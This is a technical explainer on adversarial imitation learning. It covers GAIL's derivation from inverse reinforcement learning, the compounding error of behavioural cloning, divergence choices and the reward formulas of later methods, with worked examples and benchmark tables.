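# Adversarial imitation learning: learning a reward from demonstrations, and what happens when the demonstrations are noisy

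## Learning to act from examples when no reward is given

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. This suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe with a numerical reward, such as grasping an object or driving a car. Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods that train a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and use that network's output as the agent's reward. The quality of this reward depends on the recordings, and those made outside a simulator usually contain noise or mistakes.

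### States, actions and occupancy

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is the rule, in practice usually a neural network, that gives the agent's action (or a distribution over actions) in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward r(s,a) at every step and looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

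Suppose a vehicle is either on a path or in a ditch. Driving straight keeps it on the path, and swerving puts it in the ditch, where it stays. The reward is 1 for each step on the path, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An expert who always drives straight earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A learner that drives straight with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise swerves, earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.263, on average.

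The occupancy measure ρ records where a policy spends its time. For each state-action pair it adds up the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action at step t, weighted by γᵗ:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The expert's occupancy measure puts all 10 units on (path, straight). The learner's puts 4.737 on (path, straight), 0.526 on (path, swerve) and 4.737 on the ditch. Many authors multiply these figures by 1 − γ so that they form a probability distribution.

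Multiplying each entry of ρ by the reward for that state-action pair and adding the results gives the return, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's return, even if nobody writes the reward down. Dividing entries of ρ also recovers the policy. For example, the learner's chance of driving straight is 4.737/(4.737 + 0.526) = 0.9. This works only for states that the policy visits, so the expert's occupancy measure doesn't show what the expert would do in the ditch.

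### The rules of the problem

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced the adversarial method GAIL, defines the version of the problem that most later work adopts. The learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the expert's actions in them. It receives no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more demonstrations, but it can act in the environment and observe what happens. Simulated benchmarks do have a true reward, but experimenters use it only to score the finished policy.

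Because the learner cannot ask the expert further questions, it cannot use a well-known remedy for the problem described next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed this remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger runs the learner's policy, has the expert label the states it reaches, adds them to the dataset and retrains. This is attractive when an expert is available during training, but impossible with a fixed set of recordings.

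### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method in this setting, trains the policy without interacting with the environment. It uses supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output, and typically minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations.

The weakness is that the policy's own actions determine the states it sees next. One wrong action can take it to a state that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, where it has no guidance and will probably err again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, the episode lasts H steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The chance that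 the policy leaves the expert's track at some point is at most about Hε, and it may then incur loss for up to H steps, so the extra loss can reach H²ε. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, since cloning does this badly on some problems. In the ditch example, with ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner spends an average of about 4.8 steps per episode in the ditch, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over.

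For more than a decade researchers took the quadratic growth as a basic defect of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the matter. Their analysis concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, where earlier theory had mostly counted wrong actions. Let n be the number of expert trajectories, R the largest total reward an episode can pay, and |Π| the number of policies that the learner can choose among. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most

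8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

and H does not appear. The proof compares whole episodes. Run the expert, and take the probability that the learner would have chosen differently at some step; then run the learner, and take the probability that the expert would have. The two probabilities are equal, because up to the first disagreement the two runs are the same run. An episode without any disagreement earns exactly what the expert earns, and one with a disagreement loses at most R. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the distribution of whole trajectories, and this pushes the chance of any disagreement down in proportion to 1/n however long the episode is.

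Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, since it starts from a given per-step error. The newer result requires the learner's policy class to contain the expert and the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as neural policies normally do. With separate parameters for each step, an extra factor of H returns. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly with H. If the expert acts partly at random, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of trajectories needed grows with H² again.

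Foster and colleagues trained a fresh network to clone an expert network of the same architecture on Walker2d, a simulated walking task. They kept the expert's total reward constant and varied the episode length, and the clone's shortfall stayed roughly the same. Using the same architecture guarantees the first condition, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which is the condition most likely to fail outside the laboratory. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning performance depended strongly on the horizon in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, and suggested that the mismatch between expert and policy class may matter more here than a shortage of data.

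Imitation is also harder when actions are continuous, as they are for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to estimate the expert's policy in a very strict sense, which it cannot do when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuum of actions. They construct systems where the expert is smooth and disturbances die away by themselves, yet any smooth deterministic learner has an execution error exponentially larger in H than its error on the demonstrations. This is a worst-case result, so it does not contradict the flat curve on Walker2d. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth in error, and so can demonstrations that cover the states widely enough. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve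 Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that committing to chunks of k actions reduces the compounding factor from 2ᴴ to about (k+1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of four, the factor falls from about a million to about three thousand.

All these results assume the expert performs well. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the expert's actions are noisy, a learner that has only recorded demonstrations can need exponentially many of them to match the noise-free expert.

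### Inverse reinforcement learning

The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every method that learns from expert data alone, but not to methods that also act in the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older of these, looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. If the learner swerves into a ditch during training, it receives a low reward because the expert never went there, and so it learns not to swerve, whereas a cloned policy gets no comparable signal.

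The reward inferred from demonstrations is ambiguous. Ng and Russell, who first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists its most obvious sources. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two quite different rewards may also fit the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who drives a vehicle straight along a path is optimal whether the reward is for being on the path or for the action of driving straight. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not help. They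 show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reduce the ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning a person's real preferences requires the right reward, while any reward that produces a good imitation is enough for imitating them. The two candidate rewards give the same driving on the vehicle's path, but they would give different driving if the path started to bend.

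Computation is the other drawback. Classic methods alternate between choosing a reward under which the expert beats the current policy by as much as possible and training a policy to do well under that reward. Each round contains a full reinforcement learning problem, which is usually harder than the imitation problem itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like the number of actions raised to the power H, the number of steps. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million. They start some training episodes from states in the demonstrations, which removes most of the exploration, but using only such starts can bring back quadratic compounding of errors. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*,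 use expert transitions directly in the inner learner's training. On four simulated tasks, their method reached 70% of expert performance between 2.13 and 18 times faster than their baseline.

Ho and Ermon proved that if the search allows any reward, with no penalty on its form, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. For imitation, then, the goal can be stated directly as matching occupancy measures, and the learned reward is a means to that end. But exact matching is useless in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and a policy that matched them exactly would never visit those pairs. The learner needs a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, so that it can reduce large differences and tolerate small ones.

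### Three distances between distributions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average, over samples from P, of log(P/Q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. In the ditch example, the divergence from the expert's normalised occupancy measure to the learner's is log(1/0.474), about 0.75. The divergence from the learner's to the expert's is infinite, because the learner visits the ditch and the expert never does.

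Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their even mixture. For the expert and learner, it is 0.23. (Ho and Ermon add the two terms without halving, so their value is twice as large.) Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches whenever the distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are.

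The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of dirt into another, where work is the amount of dirt times the distance it travels. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the simplest case, with all of one distribution at 0 and all of the other at 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 10. If the second distribution moves to 1, the distance falls to 1, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2 throughout. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) uses a similar example, two parallel lines that approach each other, to argue that a network can learn from the Wasserstein distance by small steps where the other two measures offer no direction. However, somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between two states or two actions.

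Equivalently, the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between the average values of a function f under the two distributions, where f may not change by more than 1 per unit of distance. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning because, if we treat f as a reward, the f that gives the largest difference is the reward that most favours the expert over the learner, subject to the limit on its steepness.

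### The test tasks and the scale

Most experiments in this field use tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent reads the positions and velocities of a jointed body and sets the forces at its joints. In Walker2d, for example, a two-legged stick figure has to walk to the right. The true reward is higher for moving forward and staying upright, with a small penalty for excessive force. The "expert" is normally another neural network trained on the true reward, so its demonstrations are clean unless the experimenters add noise.

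Raw returns differ greatly between tasks, so Ho and Ermon rescaled them:

scaled return = (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a learner can do worse than the random policy and the expert need not be optimal. The table gives the tasks' dimensions and returns from Ho and Ermon's experiments, with their behavioural cloning results converted to this scale. The number of demonstration trajectories, each about 50 state-action pairs long, is in brackets.

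| Task | Numbers in state / action | Random return | Expert return | Cloning, smallest dataset | Cloning, largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 11 / 2 | −43 | −4 | 0.82 (4) | 0.98 (18) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 / 3 | 14 | 3,571 | 0.01 (4) | 0.95 (25) |
| HalfCheetah | 17 / 6 | −282 | 4,463 | −0.04 (4) | 0.84 (25) |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 / 6 | 1 | 6,717 | 0.00 (4) | 0.24 (25) |
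| Ant (four legs) | 111 / 8 | −70 | 4,228 | 0.39 (4) | 0.77 (25) |
| Humanoid | 376 / 17 | 123 | 9,575 | 0.13 (80) | 0.59 (240) |

Cloning does well from four trajectories on Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target and cannot fall over. On Hopper and Walker, it does no better than chance with the same amount of data. The scores are also unsteady. On Walker, cloning scored 0.89 with 11 trajectories but 0.19 with 18. Ho and Ermon averaged each locomotion result over 50 episodes of what appears to be a single trained policy, so differences between neighbouring scores may be due as much to the training run as to the data.

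## How GAIL turns a classifier into a reward

Without a penalty on the reward function, inverse reinforcement learning reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon derived this as a special case of a theorem that covers any convex penalty and shows that each one corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between two occupancy measures. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty for which a classifier can estimate this distance.

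### From a penalty on rewards to a distance

Ho and Ermon write in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Translated into rewards, their starting point is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that prefers policies with high entropy. The entropy of a policy is the average discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over an episode, and it is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. Write J(π, r) for the return of policy π under reward r, and ψ(r) for the penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward that maximises

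J(expert, r) − max over π of [J(π, r) + entropy(π)] − ψ(r)

so that the expert does well compared with the best rival policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest J(π, r) + entropy(π) under the chosen reward.

Ho and Ermon proved that the policy at the end of these two stages is the one that minimises d(π) − entropy(π), where

d(π) = max over r of { Σ r(s,a) · [ρ_expert(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] − ψ(r) }

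The sum inside the braces is the expert's return minus the policy's. So d(π) is the largest value this difference can take under any reward, after subtracting each reward's penalty. This is the convex conjugate of ψ.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a reward to maximise the expression and the other chooses an occupancy measure to minimise it. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward player moves first, while in minimising d(π) − entropy(π) the policy player moves first. The order makes no difference because the expression is concave in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure, and any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. The entropy term guarantees a single best reply to the final reward, so both orders give the same policy.

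Because the order does not matter, the learner can alternate between improving the reward a little and improving the policy a little, instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. The theorem does not guarantee that this converges when both are neural networks, because the expression is convex in the occupancy measure but not in a network's weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved convergence for rewards built from kernel functions, a more tractable family. They showed only that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement but which may not be the best solution.

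### Choosing the penalty

If ψ is constant, the reward can grow without limit. If the policy's occupancy measure differs from the expert's anywhere, some reward makes the margin arbitrarily large, so the two measures must match exactly. Exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations. It also imposes one constraint for each state-action pair in the environment, far too many for a neural policy to satisfy.

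Two older methods go to the other extreme and allow only rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance, so ψ is zero for the allowed rewards and infinite for all others. In feature expectation matching (FEM), the squared weights add up to at most 1, and d(π) is the Euclidean distance between the expert's average features and the learner's. In game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so d(π) is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. Both methods scale to large problems, but if no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behavior, a policy can match all the feature averages and still behave differently from the expert.

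Ho and Ermon's penalty, ψ_GA, allows any reward that is positive everywhere:

ψ_GA(r) = Σ ρ_expert(s,a) · [r(s,a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s,a)))]

The penalty is an average over the expert's data, so it adapts to the demonstrations. For each expert state-action pair, the penalty is very large if the reward is close to zero, and about equal to the reward if the reward is very large. It is smallest when the reward is log 2, about 0.69.

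The reason for this odd formula appears when we put it into d(π). The expert's reward term cancels, which leaves

d(π) = max over r of Σ { ρ_expert · log(1 − e^(−r)) − ρ_π · r }

Any positive reward can be written as r = −log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, and with this substitution

d(π) = max over D of Σ { ρ_expert · log D + ρ_π · log(1 − D) }

This is the standard objective for training a classifier to distinguish expert pairs from the policy's pairs, where D(s,a) is the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that it came from the agent, or 1 minus the D used here. Their cost, log D, therefore becomes the reward −log(1 − D).) The best possible classifier outputs

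D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π)

and putting this back into the formula gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. That divergence is smallest only when the two are equal, so unlike FEM and GTAL, GAIL can in principle imitate any expert exactly. The reward works out as log(1 + ρ_expert/ρ_π). It depends only on how often the expert visits a pair relative to the policy.

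### An example with two actions

Suppose the expert and the policy visit some state equally often. The expert takes action A there with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, while the policy takes each half the time. The best classifier outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), about 0.62, for A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), about 0.29, for B. The table shows the resulting rewards and how they change as the policy changes.

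| Policy's probability of A | D for A | D for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The rewards in the top row shift the policy towards A. If the classifier then stayed fixed, the policy would earn the most reward by always taking A. Retraining the classifier prevents this. If the policy takes A too often, the retrained classifier scores B as more typical of the expert, and the higher reward for B moves the policy back towards B. The classifier's objective is −1.285 at the start and −1.386 when the policy matches the expert exactly. The difference of 0.101 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence on Ho and Ermon's scale.

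When the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator gives every state-action pair the same reward, 0.69, and that reward couldn't train a second agent from scratch. The reward is useful only during training, to correct the policy's current mistakes, so the end product of GAIL is the policy.

If the expert in the example chose B by mistake one time in five, GAIL still trains the policy to choose B one time in five.

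### The training loop

GAIL takes its training scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The policy takes the place of the image generator. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by a gradient step that raises log D on expert pairs and log(1 − D) on the policy's pairs.
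3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), and use these rewards for one step of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). This reinforcement learning algorithm limits how far the new policy may move from the old one, as measured by the KL divergence between their action distributions on the visited states.

The limit in the last step matters because the rewards are valid only near the current policy, as the two-action example showed, and because estimates from a finite number of episodes are noisy.

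TRPO evaluates an action by the total discounted reward that follows it, so GAIL accounts for the consequences of actions, which behavioral cloning ignores. The vehicle from the previous section drives straight with probability 0.9 and otherwise swerves into a ditch and stays there. An ideal discriminator gives driving straight a reward of about 1.13, and gives zero both for swerving and for being in the ditch, since the expert does neither. When later rewards are included, driving straight is worth about 6 and swerving is worth zero.

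### Results on nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on the six MuJoCo tasks described earlier and on three small classic ones: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They compared it with behavioural cloning, FEM and GTAL. All the policies and GAIL's discriminator had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. FEM, GTAL and GAIL all trained with the same amount of interaction with the environment.

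The table gives scaled returns on the MuJoCo tasks for the same smallest and largest datasets as the earlier table of cloning results. Ho and Ermon did not report results for FEM or GTAL on Reacher.

| Task | GAIL, smallest dataset | GAIL, largest dataset | FEM, largest dataset | GTAL, largest dataset | Environment steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −0.61 | 0.89 | – | – | 10 million |
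| Hopper | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 25 million |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 25 million |
| Walker | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 25 million |
| Ant | 0.76 | 0.98 | −1.18 | −0.74 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 75 million |

GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every case. On Hopper, it matched the expert with about 200 recorded pairs, while cloning scored 0.01. On Humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never reached 60%. FEM and GTAL performed about as well as GAIL on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant. This would be expected if their features could not express the four-legged expert's behavior.

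Reacher was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy on average and its results varied very widely between training runs, while cloning scored 0.82. Adding a small reward for entropy raised GAIL's score to 0.28. This was the only task where Ho and Ermon used the entropy term, although their theorem relies on it.

The advantage was also smaller on the three classic tasks. With a single trajectory, GAIL, FEM and GTAL all balanced the pole perfectly, while cloning did not. In Ho and Ermon's detailed scores, FEM is very slightly ahead of GAIL in a few cases, such as the car with one trajectory, but by much less than the variation between episodes. Their text says that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks.

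GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. That is tolerable in a simulator but usually impractical on a physical robot. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) extends this idea by also pretraining the reward from the demonstrations alone. Earlier theory had assumed that the policy and the reward both start out random.

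### What practice in the environment buys

The usual explanation for GAIL's advantage over cloning concerns how errors grow with the length of the task. For endless episodes, 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon, equal to 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Let R be the largest reward in a single step. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved that if a cloned policy's actions are within a KL divergence of ε from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits, its return falls short by at most

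2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

For GAIL the shortfall grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the bound as

2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is now the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two normalised occupancy measures. With γ at 0.99, the horizon contributes a factor of 10,000 for cloning and 100 for GAIL. The difference arises because an occupancy measure already includes the later consequences of every mistake, so nothing is left to compound.

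However, ε measures different things in the two formulas. Cloning can make its ε small by fitting the recordings, but GAIL has to reduce its ε through reinforcement learning in the environment, a drawback that *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* points out. A policy that has just learned to swerve into the ditch has a small ε in cloning's formula and a large one in GAIL's. The bounds are also loose. For the vehicle that swerves one time in ten, GAIL's formula gives a maximum shortfall of 13.6, which is more than the expert's total return of 10, while the true shortfall is 4.7.

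In Xu, Li and Yu's experiments on three MuJoCo tasks, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew when there were only three expert trajectories, but it was competitive when there were plenty of demonstrations. They do not claim that GAIL is better overall. Foster and colleagues later weakened the contrast between quadratic and linear growth somewhat by showing that cloning can also achieve linear growth when the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent its policy.

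### Why a handful of trajectories can be enough

None of this explains why GAIL works with very little data. The standard analysis for a finite number of states |S| bounds the learner's shortfall by roughly H·√(|S|/N), where H is the number of steps and N is the number of expert trajectories. With one trajectory and 1,000 steps, this bound doesn't rule out complete failure.

In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) found an explanation in the structure of the tasks. They studied tasks where a wrong action can send the agent to a bad state that it never leaves, as when a walking robot falls over. They analyzed a variant of adversarial imitation that measures distance by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions). Its shortfall on these tasks is at most of order 1, however long the episode,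 and shrinks like √(|S|/N) once there is enough data.

A learner that matches occupancy measures can use information from later steps to choose earlier actions. Suppose the vehicle sometimes starts on a side road that appears in no demonstration. Cloning has no label for that state. The occupancy-matching learner can still recover the expert's action there, because driving straight leads to the main path, where the demonstrations show the expert at every later step, while swerving leads to the ditch, where they never show the expert.

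The advantage disappears if actions don't affect which states come next. The same analysis includes problems where the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. Each step is then a separate imitation problem, and the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to H again. Ho and Ermon's scores are broadly consistent with this. GAIL's lead over cloning was largest on bodies that can fall, and it had no lead on Reacher, where the arm can't fall. HalfCheetah is less clear, since GAIL won easily there even though tipping over doesn't end the episode.

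### How many demonstrations and how much practice

More recent theory counts the demonstrations and the practice episodes separately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, analysed environments and rewards that are linear in d known features. Dividing their bound by the number of practice episodes K gives an average shortfall of order

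H² · d^(3/2) / √K + H^(3/2) · d / √N

Longer training reduces only the left-hand term. The other term depends on the number of demonstrations N, so with few demonstrations the guarantee stops improving no matter how long the agent trains.

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such guarantee for general function classes, which include neural networks and other functions that are not linear in known features. For a task of H steps, its method, OPT-AIL, comes within ε of the expert's return using a number of demonstrations proportional to H²/ε² and a number of practice episodes proportional to H⁴/ε², with further factors for the size of the function classes and the difficulty of exploring the environment. By these formulas, a task twice as long needs four times the demonstrations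 and sixteen times the practice. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, and it makes two demanding assumptions about the network that estimates future reward. The stated gain over cloning, a factor of H, is relative to a worst case in which cloning must learn a separate policy for every step.

OPT-AIL makes two changes to GAIL that help in practice. It trains the reward against data from all earlier policies rather than only the latest batch, and it uses deliberately optimistic estimates of future reward to encourage exploration. On eight tasks from DMControl, another set of simulated control problems, it trained for 500,000 environment steps, one fiftieth of what GAIL had used on Hopper. With a single expert trajectory, it was the only method tested that reached or approached expert level on tasks such as Finger Spin and Walker Run. The comparison included cloning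 and four newer imitation methods, but not GAIL.

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) analyze a learner that uses demonstrations to learn the reward and practice to learn how the environment responds to actions. Their method, MB-AIL, fits an explicit model of the environment and plans with it. The analysis implies that adversarial imitation is preferable when few rewards are plausible. With only one candidate reward, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

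Cloning is preferable when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in a highly random environment. The number of demonstrations it needs is then proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for MB-AIL. At ε = 0.05, these terms are 20 and 400, before multiplying by the other factors. Cloning only has to learn which action the expert takes in each state, and randomness in the environment does not change that. Adversarial imitation has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, which is harder when the environment is random.

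Li and colleagues also ran GAIL alongside newer methods, with 64 expert trajectories and three training runs per task. The figures are average returns.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

GAIL again beat cloning on all three tasks. On Humanoid, however, it reached only 27% of the expert's return, while Ho and Ermon's version had matched its expert. The two results are not directly comparable because the experts and implementations differed, and GAIL's score in one study does not reliably predict its score in another.

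In some of this literature, interaction also means querying the expert during training, as DAgger does. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that such queries let a learner succeed when its network can represent how much reward the expert would go on to earn after each action, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. In their experiments, querying helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. GAIL never queries the expert, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

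The choice of penalty also affects how much data is needed. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) combines a KL penalty on the policy with a penalty on the square of the reward, weighted by how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. Maximising over rewards with the squared penalty gives a distance proportional to the sum of (ρ_expert − ρ_π)²/(ρ_expert + ρ_π). With both penalties, the number of demonstrations and practice episodes needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, even when the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues and Li and colleagues had proved that, with such an expert, every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. The faster rate is therefore presumably possible because the penalties change the problem, rather than because the original one is solved more efficiently.

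## From the classifier's output to the number the agent receives

GAIL trains a classifier and then rewards the policy with −log(1 − D). These are separate steps, and many later methods keep the first and change the second. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call them density ratio estimation and reward assignment. The first step estimates the log density ratio of each state-action pair:

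ℓ(s,a) = log(ρ_expert(s,a) / ρ_policy(s,a))

A discriminator network computes a raw score, the logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In an ideal discriminator the logit equals ℓ, so the logit can be used directly as the estimate of ℓ. At ℓ = 0 the expert and the policy visit the pair equally often. At ℓ = 1 the expert visits it about 2.7 times as often as the policy, and at ℓ = −2 the policy visits it about 7.4 times as often as the expert.

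The reward assignment is the formula that turns ℓ into the policy's reward. Its only input is ℓ, so it cannot add information about the expert, but a poorly chosen formula can still make training fail completely.

### Four formulas and their divergences

Three other formulas are common besides GAIL's. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), uses ℓ itself. The second formula is log D. FAIRL, from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), uses −ℓ·e^ℓ. In the table, softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ).

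| Reward | Formula | Divergence | Sign and bounds | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | softplus(ℓ) | Jensen-Shannon | always positive, no upper bound | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| AIRL | ℓ | KL from policy to expert | either sign, unbounded | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| log D | −softplus(−ℓ) | one without a name | always negative, no lower bound | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·e^ℓ | KL from expert to policy | at most 0.37, no lower bound | 0.27 | 0 | −2.72 |

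Papers do not use these names consistently. Ghasemipour and colleagues give log D as GAIL's reward, probably because Ho and Ermon define D the other way round. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) still uses the log D form, applying it to language models.

Every divergence in the table is an f-divergence, which is the average of f(ρ_policy/ρ_expert) over the expert's visits for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. If the policy visits one pair slightly more often, the divergence changes in proportion to the slope f′ at that pair's ratio. A reward of −f′ therefore moves the policy towards a smaller divergence. This reward is ℓ − 1 for the KL divergence from policy to expert and softplus(ℓ) − log 2 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Chirra and colleagues drop the constants 1 and log 2, which is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total reward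 then shifts by the same amount.

AIRL's reward has the same slope at every ℓ, so it encourages the policy to visit neglected pairs as strongly as it discourages overused ones. GAIL's reward is nearly flat for strongly negative ℓ. It mostly encourages visits to neglected pairs, and it gives almost the same reward to a pair that the policy overuses by a factor of seven as to one that it overuses by a factor of a thousand. The log D reward does the opposite, differing little among neglected pairs and heavily penalizing overused ones.

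FAIRL's reward, −ℓ·e^ℓ, is highest at ℓ = −1, where the policy already visits a pair 2.7 times as often as the expert, and it is strongly negative for pairs that the policy visits much less often than the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues justify this reward by its average over the policy's visits, which is exactly minus the KL divergence from expert to policy. They expect the policy to start in regions that the expert rarely visits and gradually move inwards to those the expert visits often.

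However, reinforcement learning changes the policy while holding the reward fixed, so the average is a poor guide. At the start of the earlier two-action example, the policy chooses A too rarely. GAIL's and AIRL's rewards both favour A, with AIRL giving 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. FAIRL gives −0.75 for A and 0.37 for B, so it favours B, which the policy already chooses too often. It still favours B when the policy chooses A with probability 0.7.

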